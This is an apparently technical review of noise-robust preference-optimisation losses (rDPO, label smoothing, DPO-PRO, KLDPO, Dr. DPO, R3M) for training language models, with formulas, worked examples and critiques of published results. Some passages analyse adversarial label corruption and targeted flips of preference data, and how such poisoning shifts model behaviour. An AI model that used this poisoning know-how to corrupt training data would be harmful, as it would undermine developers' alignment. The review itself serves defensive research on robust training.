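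Zhou and colleagues also study a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole dataset and then replaces up to a fraction α of the labels with any values. They call the noise model behind rDPO strictly weaker. They prove that when a dataset has both random flips for privacy and deliberate corruption, the corruption does more harm if it comes after the flips. The formula for the corrected share suggests why. If 1% of the labels are corrupted before the flips, the flips shrink the effect and the correction restores it to 1%. If 1% are corrupted afterwards, the flips haven't diluted the effect, so the correction multiplies it by 1 / (1 − 2ε), which makes it 5% at ε = 0.4.

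Even when its assumptions hold, noise correction needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues find that, at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels as DPO needs clean ones to reach the same guarantee. This is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times at 0.4. Their general bound on the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, or with the square root when the data cover all the features well. Zhou and colleagues obtain the square-root rate for the same noise model. Both results on the policy assume log-linear policies or linear rewards.

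### Why the corrected loss has no floor

The corrected loss on a single label has no lower bound. As the margin m grows, the loss falls below zero and approaches the line −εm / (1 − 2ε). When ε = 0.1, it is −0.33 at a margin of 3, −0.75 at 6 and −2.5 at 20.

Late in training, under correction with ε = 0.1, the loss gradient with respect to the margin stays at least 0.125 in magnitude on a label the model has already fitted, however large the margin becomes. At a margin of 6, this is about fifty times the gradient of the nominal loss. If the network is flexible enough to fit every label separately, training with correction drives every margin towards infinity, including those on mislabelled pairs. The nominal loss does the same, but ever more slowly.

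The corrected loss keeps the margin finite only when labels disagree enough. A pair with several labels has a finite best margin only if the share favouring A lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. With ten labels and ε = 0.1, an eight-to-two split gives the finite margin of 1.95 from the example above, but at nine to one the margin grows without limit. With only one label per pair, labels have to be averaged across similar pairs through the network's shared parameters, which works only if the network hasn't memorised the individual labels.

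Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the implicit rewards are bounded. They also avoided it in their main experiment, perhaps by design, by training for 1,000 steps with batches of 16 on 10,000 pairs, which is fewer than two passes over each pair on average. A developer who trains for many epochs would not be protected in this way.

Another way to use a known flip rate is to maximise the probability of the noisy labels themselves. The loss is then −log[(1 − ε)·σ(m) + ε·σ(−m)]. For the pair with 80% of labels for A, it also gives a fitted probability of 0.875, and on a single label it never falls below −log(1 − ε), or 0.105 at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because its average over random flips does not equal the clean loss. However, with many labels per pair, the two losses have the same optimum even though their values differ. They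 also derive label smoothing as an upper bound on this loss. The bound is a poor substitute, since minimising it lowers the fitted probability from 0.80 to 0.74, while minimising the original loss raises it to 0.875.

### Different losses under one name

Some later papers describe rDPO incorrectly. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite Chowdhury and colleagues for rDPO, but they print the weighted average with a plus sign, which is the label smoothing formula, and interpret ε as a smoothing factor. Their theorem relating their own method to rDPO is therefore about label smoothing. They also report that rDPO slightly outperformed DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions. The length-controlled win rates were 47.8% against 46.8% for Llama 3 8B and 23.7% against 22.5% for Mistral 7B. These results are hard to use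 without knowing whether they came from the rDPO loss or the label smoothing loss.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) discuss Chowdhury and colleagues' loss among earlier work in *PLC-DPO*, but for their rDPO baseline they cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality in DPO. This makes it unclear which method the baseline is. Sun and colleagues list Park and colleagues' method separately as R-DPO. The quickest check when reading a comparison is the sign in front of the flipped-label loss, which is minus for correction and plus for smoothing.

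### Experiments with random flips

Noise correction performs best in the test that matches its assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. They also trained separate reward models on the same kind of data and optimised policies against them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

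| Mean true reward after training | Clean labels, nominal loss | Noisy labels, nominal loss | Noisy labels, smoothing | Noisy labels, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model with PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the separate reward model. One possible reason is that in DPO the target margin directly determines how far the policy moves from the reference. If the clean labels all favour one response, a 40% flip rate leaves 60% of the labels in its favour, and smoothing with ε = 0.4 fits a probability of only 0.52. This gives a margin of 0.08, so the policy barely needs to move. With a separate reward model, PPO can still optimise a reward whose differences are small. A lower β would let the smoothed DPO policy move further for the same margin, so part of its deficit may reflect the choice of β more than poor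 handling of noise.

In the same paper, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the flip rate. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used 0.1 for cDPO as well. With Llama 2 7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. The order was the same for GPT-2 Large. These results favour correction, although tuning ε only for rDPO gave it an advantage over smoothing.

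Cho and colleagues report much worse results for the method they call rDPO. They used it to train Qwen2.5 1.5B on preference data with randomly flipped labels, then compared the model's answers on 80 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped data. The win rate of rDPO was 49% with 5% of labels flipped, 35% with 20% flipped and 27% with 30% flipped. In another test, with Qwen2.5 7B and 30% of labels flipped, rDPO won 48% of comparisons on one dataset and 42% on another against DPO trained on the same noisy labels, so it gave no benefit over ignoring the noise. The name rDPO could refer to Chowdhury and colleagues' loss or to the length-regularised method. These results are relevant to noise correction only if it refers to Chowdhury and colleagues' loss, in which case the film-review result does not carry over to ordinary chat data.

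Without added noise, neither label smoothing nor rDPO improved much on DPO. Cho and colleagues compared both with DPO for three models on seven sets of prompts, using a reward model as the judge. Label smoothing won more than half of the comparisons in 3 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set, and rDPO did so in 7. Most of the differences were a few percentage points and came from single training runs, but label smoothing did worse than DPO too consistently for chance alone to explain it.

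### Flips aimed at the clearest pairs

An attacker corrupting a reward model has no reason to flip labels at random. Jian and Yang compared random flips with a targeted attack that flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in true reward. Their comparison is the most direct test so far of the worst-case penalty against noise correction.

Jian and Yang built the preference data from short social-media texts labelled by emotion. A language model took the first four tokens of each text and generated eight continuations. A reward model scored each continuation with a weight of 0.8 on fear and 0.2 on anger, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring continuations formed a pair. Jian and Yang then swapped the labels on 10% to 40% of the training pairs, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the result, and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly. The comparison included DPO, rDPO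 and Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

Jian and Yang switched off TPO's prompt and group defences for this experiment, so what they call TPO here is the label penalty alone.

Accuracy fell for every method as the share of flipped labels rose. Under random flips, rDPO was the most accurate, while the penalty was generally more accurate than DPO and close to Dr.DPO. When the attack targeted the largest differences, Dr.DPO did well at low flip rates, but the penalty overtook all the other methods at high ones.

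Both results are consistent with the formulas. rDPO assumes random flips, and it performed best under them even though Jian and Yang tried only 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for ε, all well below the highest flip rate. A better-matched value might have increased its lead. In the targeted attack, the wrong labels are on the pairs that differ most, so they all push the shared parameters in a similar direction, and correction strengthens that push. The penalty limits the margin once the model starts to rank a pair as its wrong label does, which limits how far the error spreads to other pairs. Jian and Yang similarly suggest that penalising large margins reduces overconfidence, though they did not test this separately.

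The experiment does not show whether the penalty's adversarial derivation matters. Label smoothing has the same slope as the penalty at every positive margin, but Jian and Yang did not include it among the baselines. It might have done as well or better, since it also reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model's predictions. The worst-case guarantee also does not cover the attack. The largest radius they tried allows each label to flip with probability 0.2, whereas the attacker flips the chosen labels with certainty and leaves the rest unchanged. An adversary with one budget for the whole dataset would match the attack more closely.

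### Noise that depends on the content

Accidental errors can be systematic too, for example when annotators favour long answers. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) added such biases to preference data and trained Llama 2 7B with several losses. In the length experiment, the biased examples were pairs where the preferred response was much longer. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

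| Loss | Win rate, 30% biased | Average length in tokens, 30% biased | Win rate, 50% biased | Average length in tokens, 50% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| Smoothing (cDPO) | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| Correction (rDPO) | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |

Correction produced the longest answers of the three and smoothing the shortest, as the worked example predicts for one-sided errors, where correction exaggerates the bias in the labels and smoothing dampens it. Correction nevertheless had a higher win rate than smoothing, which is difficult to interpret. With correction, the model may have learned more of what makes an answer good along with the bias, or GPT-4 may have favoured longer answers. Comparing only answers of similar length would help to separate these explanations.

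A second experiment flipped labels on pairs where one response was much more harmful than the other. As the share of flipped examples rose from 5% to 15%, the average harmfulness score of answers rose from 3.38 to 3.96 for rDPO and from 3.51 to 3.67 for DPO, but fell from 3.76 to 3.28 for label smoothing. Flipping more labels is unlikely to have made a model safer, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. When Afzali and colleagues combined the two biases, answers from models trained with the three losses were almost equally harmful, with scores between 2.49 and 2.62 and rDPO the lowest.

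Their own method gave shorter answers than all three losses in both the length and the combined experiments, and lower harmfulness scores wherever they measured harm. It first trains the model to display each bias when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, then steers the final policy away from that behaviour. It needs a separate set of examples for each bias the developer wants to remove. Smoothing, correction and the worst-case penalty need no such examples, but they use only the margin of each pair, so they cannot distinguish a preference for length from a preference for quality.

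## Penalties that grow with each label's uncertainty

Smoothing, correction and the worst-case flip penalty apply a single error rate or radius to every pair, whether its annotators agreed or split evenly. In 2025, Kim and colleagues introduced DPO-PRO (DPO with preference robustness), which instead starts from a soft label q for each pair and lets the adversary shift q further when it is close to one half. Its penalty is strongest on pairs that divide annotators and zero on pairs with a single yes-or-no label. In its main benchmark, DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO at moderate noise, and clearly better only when the noise was heavy enough to reverse the preferences.

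### A chi-squared limit on each soft label

Let m again be the first response's reward minus the second's. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The left-hand side is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions. As before, the adversary moves the label as far as it can against the model's preference. If m is positive, it lowers the probability to

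p = max(0, q − √(ρq(1 − q))),

and if m is negative, it raises the probability to min(1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))). The worst-case penalty is the size of this shift times |m|.

For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.008, the shift is √(0.008 × 0.21) ≈ 0.041, so the model's best fit is a probability of 0.659 instead of 0.7. At ρ = 0.1, the shift is 0.145 and the best fit is 0.555.

| Soft label q | Fitted probability, ρ = 0.008 | Fitted probability, ρ = 0.03 | Fitted probability, ρ = 0.1 |
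|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.515 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.659 | 0.621 | 0.555 |
| 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.805 |
| 0.99 | 0.981 | 0.973 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model fits a pair as an exact tie if q lies within ½√(ρ/(1 + ρ)) of one half. At ρ = 0.1, this covers every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65. At ρ = 0.008, it covers only those between 0.46 and 0.54.

The square root has a good statistical justification. If q is the share of n votes for the first response, its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), which equals the adversary's shift when ρ = 1/n. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows for one standard error in a panel of ten, and a radius of 0.008 for one standard error in a panel of 125. The formula suits small panels better than large ones because q is already accurate in a large panel.

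Uncertain labels have the largest shift in probability but not the largest loss of reward margin. At ρ = 0.1, the best margin falls from 4.60 to 3.14 for q = 0.99 and from 0.85 to 0.22 for q = 0.7. The absolute drop is larger for the confident pair, but about two thirds of its margin remains, compared with only about a quarter for the uncertain pair.

The limits at 0 and 1 in the formula, which Kim and colleagues call clipping, rarely matter at these radii. At ρ = 0.1, they apply only if the model prefers a response that fewer than about 9% of the votes favour. More importantly, the penalty pulls the model harder towards a label it disagrees with, which is harmful if the label is wrong. With q = 0.7 and a margin of −1, for example, the penalty changes the slope of the loss from −0.431 to −0.576.

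DPO-PRO adds almost no computation to training, since each step only computes p and uses it in place of q in the ordinary gradient. Kim and colleagues prove that this gives the exact gradient of the robust loss. They assume that the adversary has a unique best choice, which is false when the margin is exactly zero, because every p then gives the same loss. Pairs in the tie zone end up at this margin, but the practical effect should be small because training steps back and forth across zero.

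### Yes-or-no labels

With a yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1 and the chi-squared formula divides by zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the limit as (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q). For these labels the right-hand side is zero, so the adversary cannot move p away from q at any radius. The penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Jian and Yang's fixed-size ball still penalises such labels.

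Kim and colleagues present this as a natural way to combine the two kinds of data, with yes-or-no labels treated as ground truth. But a single yes-or-no label is usually weaker evidence than an average of several, and the nominal loss pushes the margin towards infinity on such labels. DPO-PRO therefore offers no protection against over-trusting single labels, where the problem is worst.

For developers who want some protection anyway, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first, replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε, and then applying the chi-squared adversary. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the model's best fit to a single label is 0.881. Every pair now has the same uncertainty, so the labels don't distinguish near-ties from clear cases. The result is the one-sided flip penalty again. At positive margins, the smoothing and the adversary together add 0.119m to the nominal loss. At negative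 margins, the adversary raises the label to its limit of 1, which exactly cancels the smoothing. This happens whenever ε is at most ρ/(1 + ρ), and the equivalent flip radius is ε + √(ρε(1 − ε)). A developer with only yes-or-no labels could choose that radius directly.

### Earlier methods that vary by pair

Two papers from 2024 had already varied the treatment from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also starts from soft labels, but it shrinks the gradient on uncertain pairs. A pair with a soft label of 0.95 has almost its usual influence on training, while one at 0.55 has little.

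Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used a separate adversary for each pair and needed no soft labels. Their adversary picks a distribution over the two possible preferences, within a Kullback–Leibler radius ρ₀ of an even split. The problem reduces to the loss

τ·log(1 + exp(−m/τ)) + (ρ₀ − log 2)·τ,

where τ is a scale that training chooses for each pair, between a lower and an upper limit, to make the loss as small as possible. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the best margin is τ·log(p/(1 − p)). Hong and colleagues prove that τ goes to its lower limit when p is close to one half and to its upper limit otherwise.

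They illustrate the loss with limits of 0.1 and 5. With those limits and ρ₀ = 0.1, the switch comes at p ≈ 0.72. A pair with 70% support gets a margin of 0.08, and a pair with 75% support gets 5.49, five times the margin under the Bradley–Terry model. The method therefore makes the model more confident about clear pairs, whereas DPO-PRO only makes it less confident. For a single label with a margin of 6, the loss has a slope of −0.23, about ninety times as steep as the nominal loss, whether or not the label is correct.

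This isn't a defect in the method, because Hong and colleagues wanted reward models that separate good and bad behaviour more sharply for the policy that trains on them, an aim they call orthogonal to distributional robustness. They report better policies on robotic control tasks and with Llama 2 7B. But the method shows that using an adversary in the derivation does not guarantee a cautious reward model.

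### Where the soft labels come from

DPO-PRO depends on the quality of q. Kim and colleagues list several ways to obtain it:

- average the votes of several annotators
- ask an AI judge the same question repeatedly and average its answers
- ask the judge for a numerical preference score
- read off the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens for each verdict
- convert the scores of an existing reward model into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.

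Votes are the most direct source of soft labels, but small panels often agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, a panel of three is unanimous 52% of the time. In those cases the soft label is 0 or 1 and the penalty vanishes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports a related problem with CIFAR-10H, a set of images labelled by many people. With only a few votes per image, training on the individual votes worked better than training on their average, especially where the average was far from the full panel's view. DPO-PRO can't use this approach, because individual votes are yes-or-no labels and carry no penalty.

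Querying a judge repeatedly has the same weakness. A judge that would choose the first response 90% of the time gives the same answer all ten times in ten queries with probability 0.35. Repetition also measures only the judge's consistency, and a judge with a steady preference for long answers will be perfectly consistent but often wrong.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared ways of getting a probability from a judge on 490 pairs. Where the token probabilities most strongly favoured the first response, they averaged 0.98, but that response was preferred in only 61% of the reference labels. Asking the judge directly for a probability reduced the mean error across all confidence levels from 0.27 to 0.12, though its most confident answers still averaged 0.88 against an actual rate of 76%. Judges tend to be overconfident, a problem that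 *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined in 14 models. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes using linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to get more reliable probabilities.

DPO-PRO can correct mild overconfidence in a judge, but it gives the least protection where the judge is most confident. With a radius of ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.88, the model's best fit is 0.78, close to the actual 0.76. With q = 0.98, the best fit at the same radius is 0.94, far above the actual 0.61, and the adversary could reach 0.61 only if ρ were about 7. If the judge assigns 0.95 to the worse response, the model's best fit still favours that response, at 0.88.

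Like the flip penalty, DPO-PRO cannot reverse a label at any radius, but Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, can. It compares each label with the margin of the model being trained and treats the pair as correctly labelled, flipped or tied. This helps with confident errors only if the model has already learned from the rest of the data to rank such pairs correctly.

### Results on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 60,000 preference pairs, with Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft. They took the true preference for each pair from a reward model, Eurus 7B, and converted its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then mixed each soft label with its opposite:

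noisy q = (1 − α)·q + α·(1 − q).

The noise level α was 0, 0.3 or 0.6. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, and a reward model scored them. The baselines were DPO and Dr.DPO.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini win rate, α = 0 | Win rate, α = 0.3 | Win rate, α = 0.6 | Mean reward, α = 0 | Mean reward, α = 0.3 | Mean reward, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
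| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 781 | 656 | 499 |

Kim and colleagues' results contradict their claim that DPO-PRO beat the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures. At α = 0.3, both DPO and Dr.DPO had a higher mean reward than DPO-PRO at any radius. Their win rates as judged by the reward model were also higher, at 28.2% and 29.1%, against at most 27.8% for DPO-PRO. With clean labels, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 was the worst method on all three measures.

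Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) corrected the summary in a later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, which appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. They acknowledge there that DPO-PRO performs worse than the baselines at α = 0.3 and does poorly on clean labels at the largest radius. The abstract still describes a consistent improvement in robustness to noise.

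The results at α = 0.3 follow from the formula. The noise turns a certain preference (q = 1) into q = 0.7, which still favours the right response and gives DPO a best margin of 0.85. At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO discards much of this weak but correct signal. It reduces the margin to 0.22, and it fits every pair whose original q was between about 0.12 and 0.88 as a tie. At q = 0.7 and the β of 0.25 that Kim and colleagues used, DPO's best policy shifts the odds between the two responses about 30-fold relative to the reference model, while DPO-PRO's shifts them 2.4-fold.

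At α = 0.6 the noise reverses every preference that isn't an exact tie. A pair with q = 1 becomes 0.4, so the training data favour the worse response, and any method that learns less from them will do better. The noisy labels all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the tie zone at ρ = 0.1, so DPO-PRO's best solution is to leave the model unchanged. The comparison doesn't include the model before preference training, which would presumably have scored about as well as DPO-PRO. A developer is also unlikely to face this situation, since they could easily improve the data by swapping every label.

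The test may not exercise the feature that sets DPO-PRO apart. In the usage example from the reward model's documentation, OpenBMB's *Eurus RM 7b*, the two responses' scores differ by 47.44. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such a gap into a probability that a computer rounds to 1. Unless the scores were scaled down first, many clean soft labels would have been practically 0 or 1, with no penalty. At α = 0.3 they would all have become 0.7 or 0.3, so the penalty would have had the same weight on nearly every pair. However, the clean results vary with the radius, so either a good number of pairs had less extreme labels or the differences between runs are partly chance.

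### Rewards for a maternal-health programme

The other experiment uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. In the simulation, health workers can call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A language model receives an instruction, such as to prioritise young mothers with low incomes, and writes a one-line reward function. A standard planning method then turns the function into a calling policy.

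For each of 190 instructions, Kim and colleagues generated 20 reward functions and sampled 50 pairs, for a total of 9,500. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting policies ten times per pair, and q was the share of votes for one of the two policies. They trained Llama 3 8B on these soft labels and measured how often its policies beat those from the reward functions in the data, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

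| Noise level | DPO | Dr.DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

Noise nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate, which needs explaining. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO would barely change the model, because even a unanimous vote has a best fit of only 0.555 and any pair with eight or fewer votes out of ten for one side becomes a tie. Learning less would be an advantage if training on this judge's preferences did harm, but then DPO on clean labels, which learns the most, should have scored worst, and it scored 55.0%. On clean labels, DPO-PRO differs from DPO only in lowering the targets on split votes, and nothing in the formula suggests that this should reduce the win rate by 20 percentage points.

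Chance probably accounts for part of the pattern. If a fifth of the instructions were held out for testing, with one comparison each, each win rate would have a standard error of about eight points. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a rise of 28.6 points, but results also vary between training runs.

The later version repeated the task with Phi-3-mini, and the jump did not recur. Kim and colleagues also added each policy's reward under human-written functions, a measure that does not depend on a judge.

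| Method | Human-designed reward, α = 0 | Human-designed reward, α = 0.3 | Win rate, α = 0 | Win rate, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

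At ρ = 0.1, noise now lowered the win rate from 17.7% to 14.4%. The win rates show no clear trend, and every method lost to the reward functions in the data more than four times out of five. The human-designed reward provides the best evidence for DPO-PRO in either paper. By that measure, DPO-PRO beat both baselines at every radius, with and without noise, and on clean labels its reward rose with each increase in ρ.

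Noise also raised the human-designed reward for every method, including DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's preferences were unreliable even before noise was added, and that the added noise kept the models from fitting spurious patterns. This is plausible and would explain why a larger radius helped, since noise and the penalty both shrink the margins. If so, a model with no preference training might have done even better, but neither version tested this. Gemini 2.0 earned 6,073 and won 24.8% of comparisons without training on this data, but it could revise its reward functions after simulating them and took far longer to produce each one.

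Kim and colleagues also show two pairs of outputs to argue that DPO-PRO interprets instructions more cautiously. Asked to prioritise midday calls to mothers registered through an NGO, the DPO model rewarded calls from 10:30 to 12:30 most and calls from 12:30 to 3:00 somewhat less, while the DPO-PRO model rewarded only the later slot. Asked to favour young and elderly mothers, both models also rewarded low education, which the instruction never mentioned, and the DPO model added low income. The narrower functions look better, but two examples are weak evidence, and the penalty limits how strongly a model prefers one function over another regardless of how narrow either is.

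## Adversaries that reweight the training data

The penalties so far come from an adversary that changes labels. A different adversary keeps the labels fixed and changes only how much each preference pair counts, giving more weight to pairs on which the model has a high loss. This is meant to prepare the model for a change in the mix of prompts. If mathematics makes up 5% of prompts in training but 30% after deployment, a reward model that is weak at mathematics will do worse in use than in testing, and giving those pairs more weight should help. But mislabelled pairs have high losses too, so the adversary also gives extra weight to wrong labels.

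### How the adversary sets the weights

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, limit the adversary by total variation. Each step of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of n pairs and compute the nominal loss ℓᵢ of each.
2. Find the weights qᵢ that make the weighted loss, Σqᵢℓᵢ, as large as possible. The weights must be non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy ½Σ|qᵢ − 1/n| ≤ ρ.
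3. Hold these weights fixed and take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

They leave the second part to a general-purpose solver, but the answer has a simple form. The adversary takes weight ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses, reducing each to zero before moving to the next, and gives it all to the pair with the highest loss. Mandal and colleagues trained with 16 pairs per GPU. If each GPU sets its own weights, the highest-loss pair counts 2.6 times as much as usual at ρ = 0.1 and 7.4 times at ρ = 0.4, where the six lowest-loss pairs get no weight. From about ρ = 0.94, a single pair determines the whole step.

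On the full dataset, the adversary would give the extra weight to one pair out of hundreds of thousands. Mandal and colleagues state that, for linear reward models, the batch version differs from the full version by at most a multiple of √(log n / n). This bound is hard to reconcile with datasets in which high losses are rare. If one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and the others have none, the full adversary raises the average loss to about ρ, but almost every batch misses that pair and has zero loss. The batch version can therefore be much milder than the problem it approximates. That is probably an advantage, since the pair with the highest loss in a large dataset is quite likely to be an error.

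*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, in a method called KLDPO. The weight of each pair is then proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), where a temperature τ replaces the radius. A smaller τ concentrates more of the weight on pairs with high losses. Since the loss is −log σ(m), the weight is proportional to σ(m)^(−1/τ). At τ = 1, it is inversely proportional to the probability that the model gives to the label.

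### Four pairs, one mislabelled

An example batch has four pairs with margins of 3, 2, 1 and −2. The last pair is mislabelled, and the model ranks its two responses correctly, so its margin is negative.

| Pair | Margin | Loss | Equal weights | Total variation, ρ = 0.1 | Total variation, ρ = 0.4 | KLDPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 2 | 0.127 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
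| C | 1 | 0.313 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| D (mislabelled) | −2 | 2.127 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| D's share of the total pull | | | 67% | 75% | 88% | 93% |

The last row multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss, which gives the pull of each label on its margin. Even with equal weights, the wrong label supplies two thirds of the pull, because the nominal loss is steepest where the model disagrees with the label. Reweighting increases that share. Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1 in their leaderboard experiments. At τ = 0.1, pair D would receive nearly all the weight in this batch. At τ = 0.005, a pair's weight grows more than sevenfold for every 0.01 of extra loss.

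A correct label on an unusual prompt could also have a margin of −2. The developer would want the extra weight in that case, but both cases have the same loss, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Reweighting does not limit the margin on a single label. It multiplies the slope of the loss by a positive number or zero, so the slope never changes sign and there is still no finite target margin. A mislabelled pair that gains extra weight keeps it until the model has fitted the wrong label, which is a severe form of over-trust.

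The effect is different if the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair. Suppose a share q of many separate labels names response A, and let m be A's reward minus B's. If A is ahead, the labels for B have the higher loss and gain weight. Under KLDPO, the two sides balance when

q / (1 − q) = exp(m·(1 + 1/τ)),

so the best margin is the log-odds of q divided by 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 1, this halves the margin. For q = 0.8 it falls from 1.39 to 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. With total variation and a dataset made up of this one pair, reweighting lowers q by ρ, exactly as the soft-label adversary does. Reweighting can therefore reduce over-trust, but only where some other label contradicts the one in question, either on the same pair or on one that the network treats as similar. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so this protection is patchy.

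### Weights that run the other way

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, also use distributionally robust optimisation to derive exponential weights for preference pairs. Their method, Dr. DPO, was a baseline in several experiments above. Its exponent has the opposite sign to KLDPO's, so pairs with a high loss get less weight. Each weight is proportional to exp(h/β′), where h = log σ(m) is the log-probability of the label and β′ is a temperature. This is σ(m) to the power 1/β′, the reciprocal of the KLDPO weight at the same temperature.

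Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution that maximises the log-probability of the labels, which is the best case, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against a worst case. Their example has two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the second with a flipped label. At β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO doubles the first pair's weight and removes the second, so the total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2. An adversary maximising the loss would double the second pair's weight and remove the first.

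In the four-pair batch, Dr. DPO at its default of β′ = 1 gives the mislabelled pair a weight of 0.04, which cuts that pair's share of the pull from 67% to 23%. At this setting, the batch loss is −log of the average probability the model gives to the labels. One wrong label can lower an average of n probabilities by at most 1/n, whereas its nominal loss has no upper limit.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar result by treating wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a separate offset δ to the margin of each pair and charges λ for every unit of it:

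log(1 + exp(−(m + δ))) + λ|δ|.

A large offset lets the model treat a label as an error without changing its rewards. For a given margin m, the best offset δ is max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0). When the offset is positive, m + δ equals log(1/λ − 1), where the slope of the loss is −λ. R3M therefore follows the nominal loss at high margins and caps the pull of any label at λ. At λ = 0.3, only pair D receives an offset (2.85), and its share of the pull is 41%.

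The contrast is clearest for a single label at different margins. The table gives the label's pull at each margin, relative to a zero-margin label in the same batch.

| Margin | Nominal | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | R3M, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 54.6 | 0.07 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 7.39 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Down-weighting high losses protects against label errors but not against overconfidence. Suppose a pair has many labels and a share q of them prefer response A. For β′ above 1, the margin that minimises Dr. DPO's loss is the log-odds of q divided by 1 − 1/β′. With q = 0.8 and β′ = 2, this margin is 2.77, twice the log-odds, and the model gives A a 0.94 probability of being preferred. At the default β′ = 1, the margin is infinite. Dr. DPO in effect treats the minority labels as mistakes, which is wrong when people honestly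 disagree.

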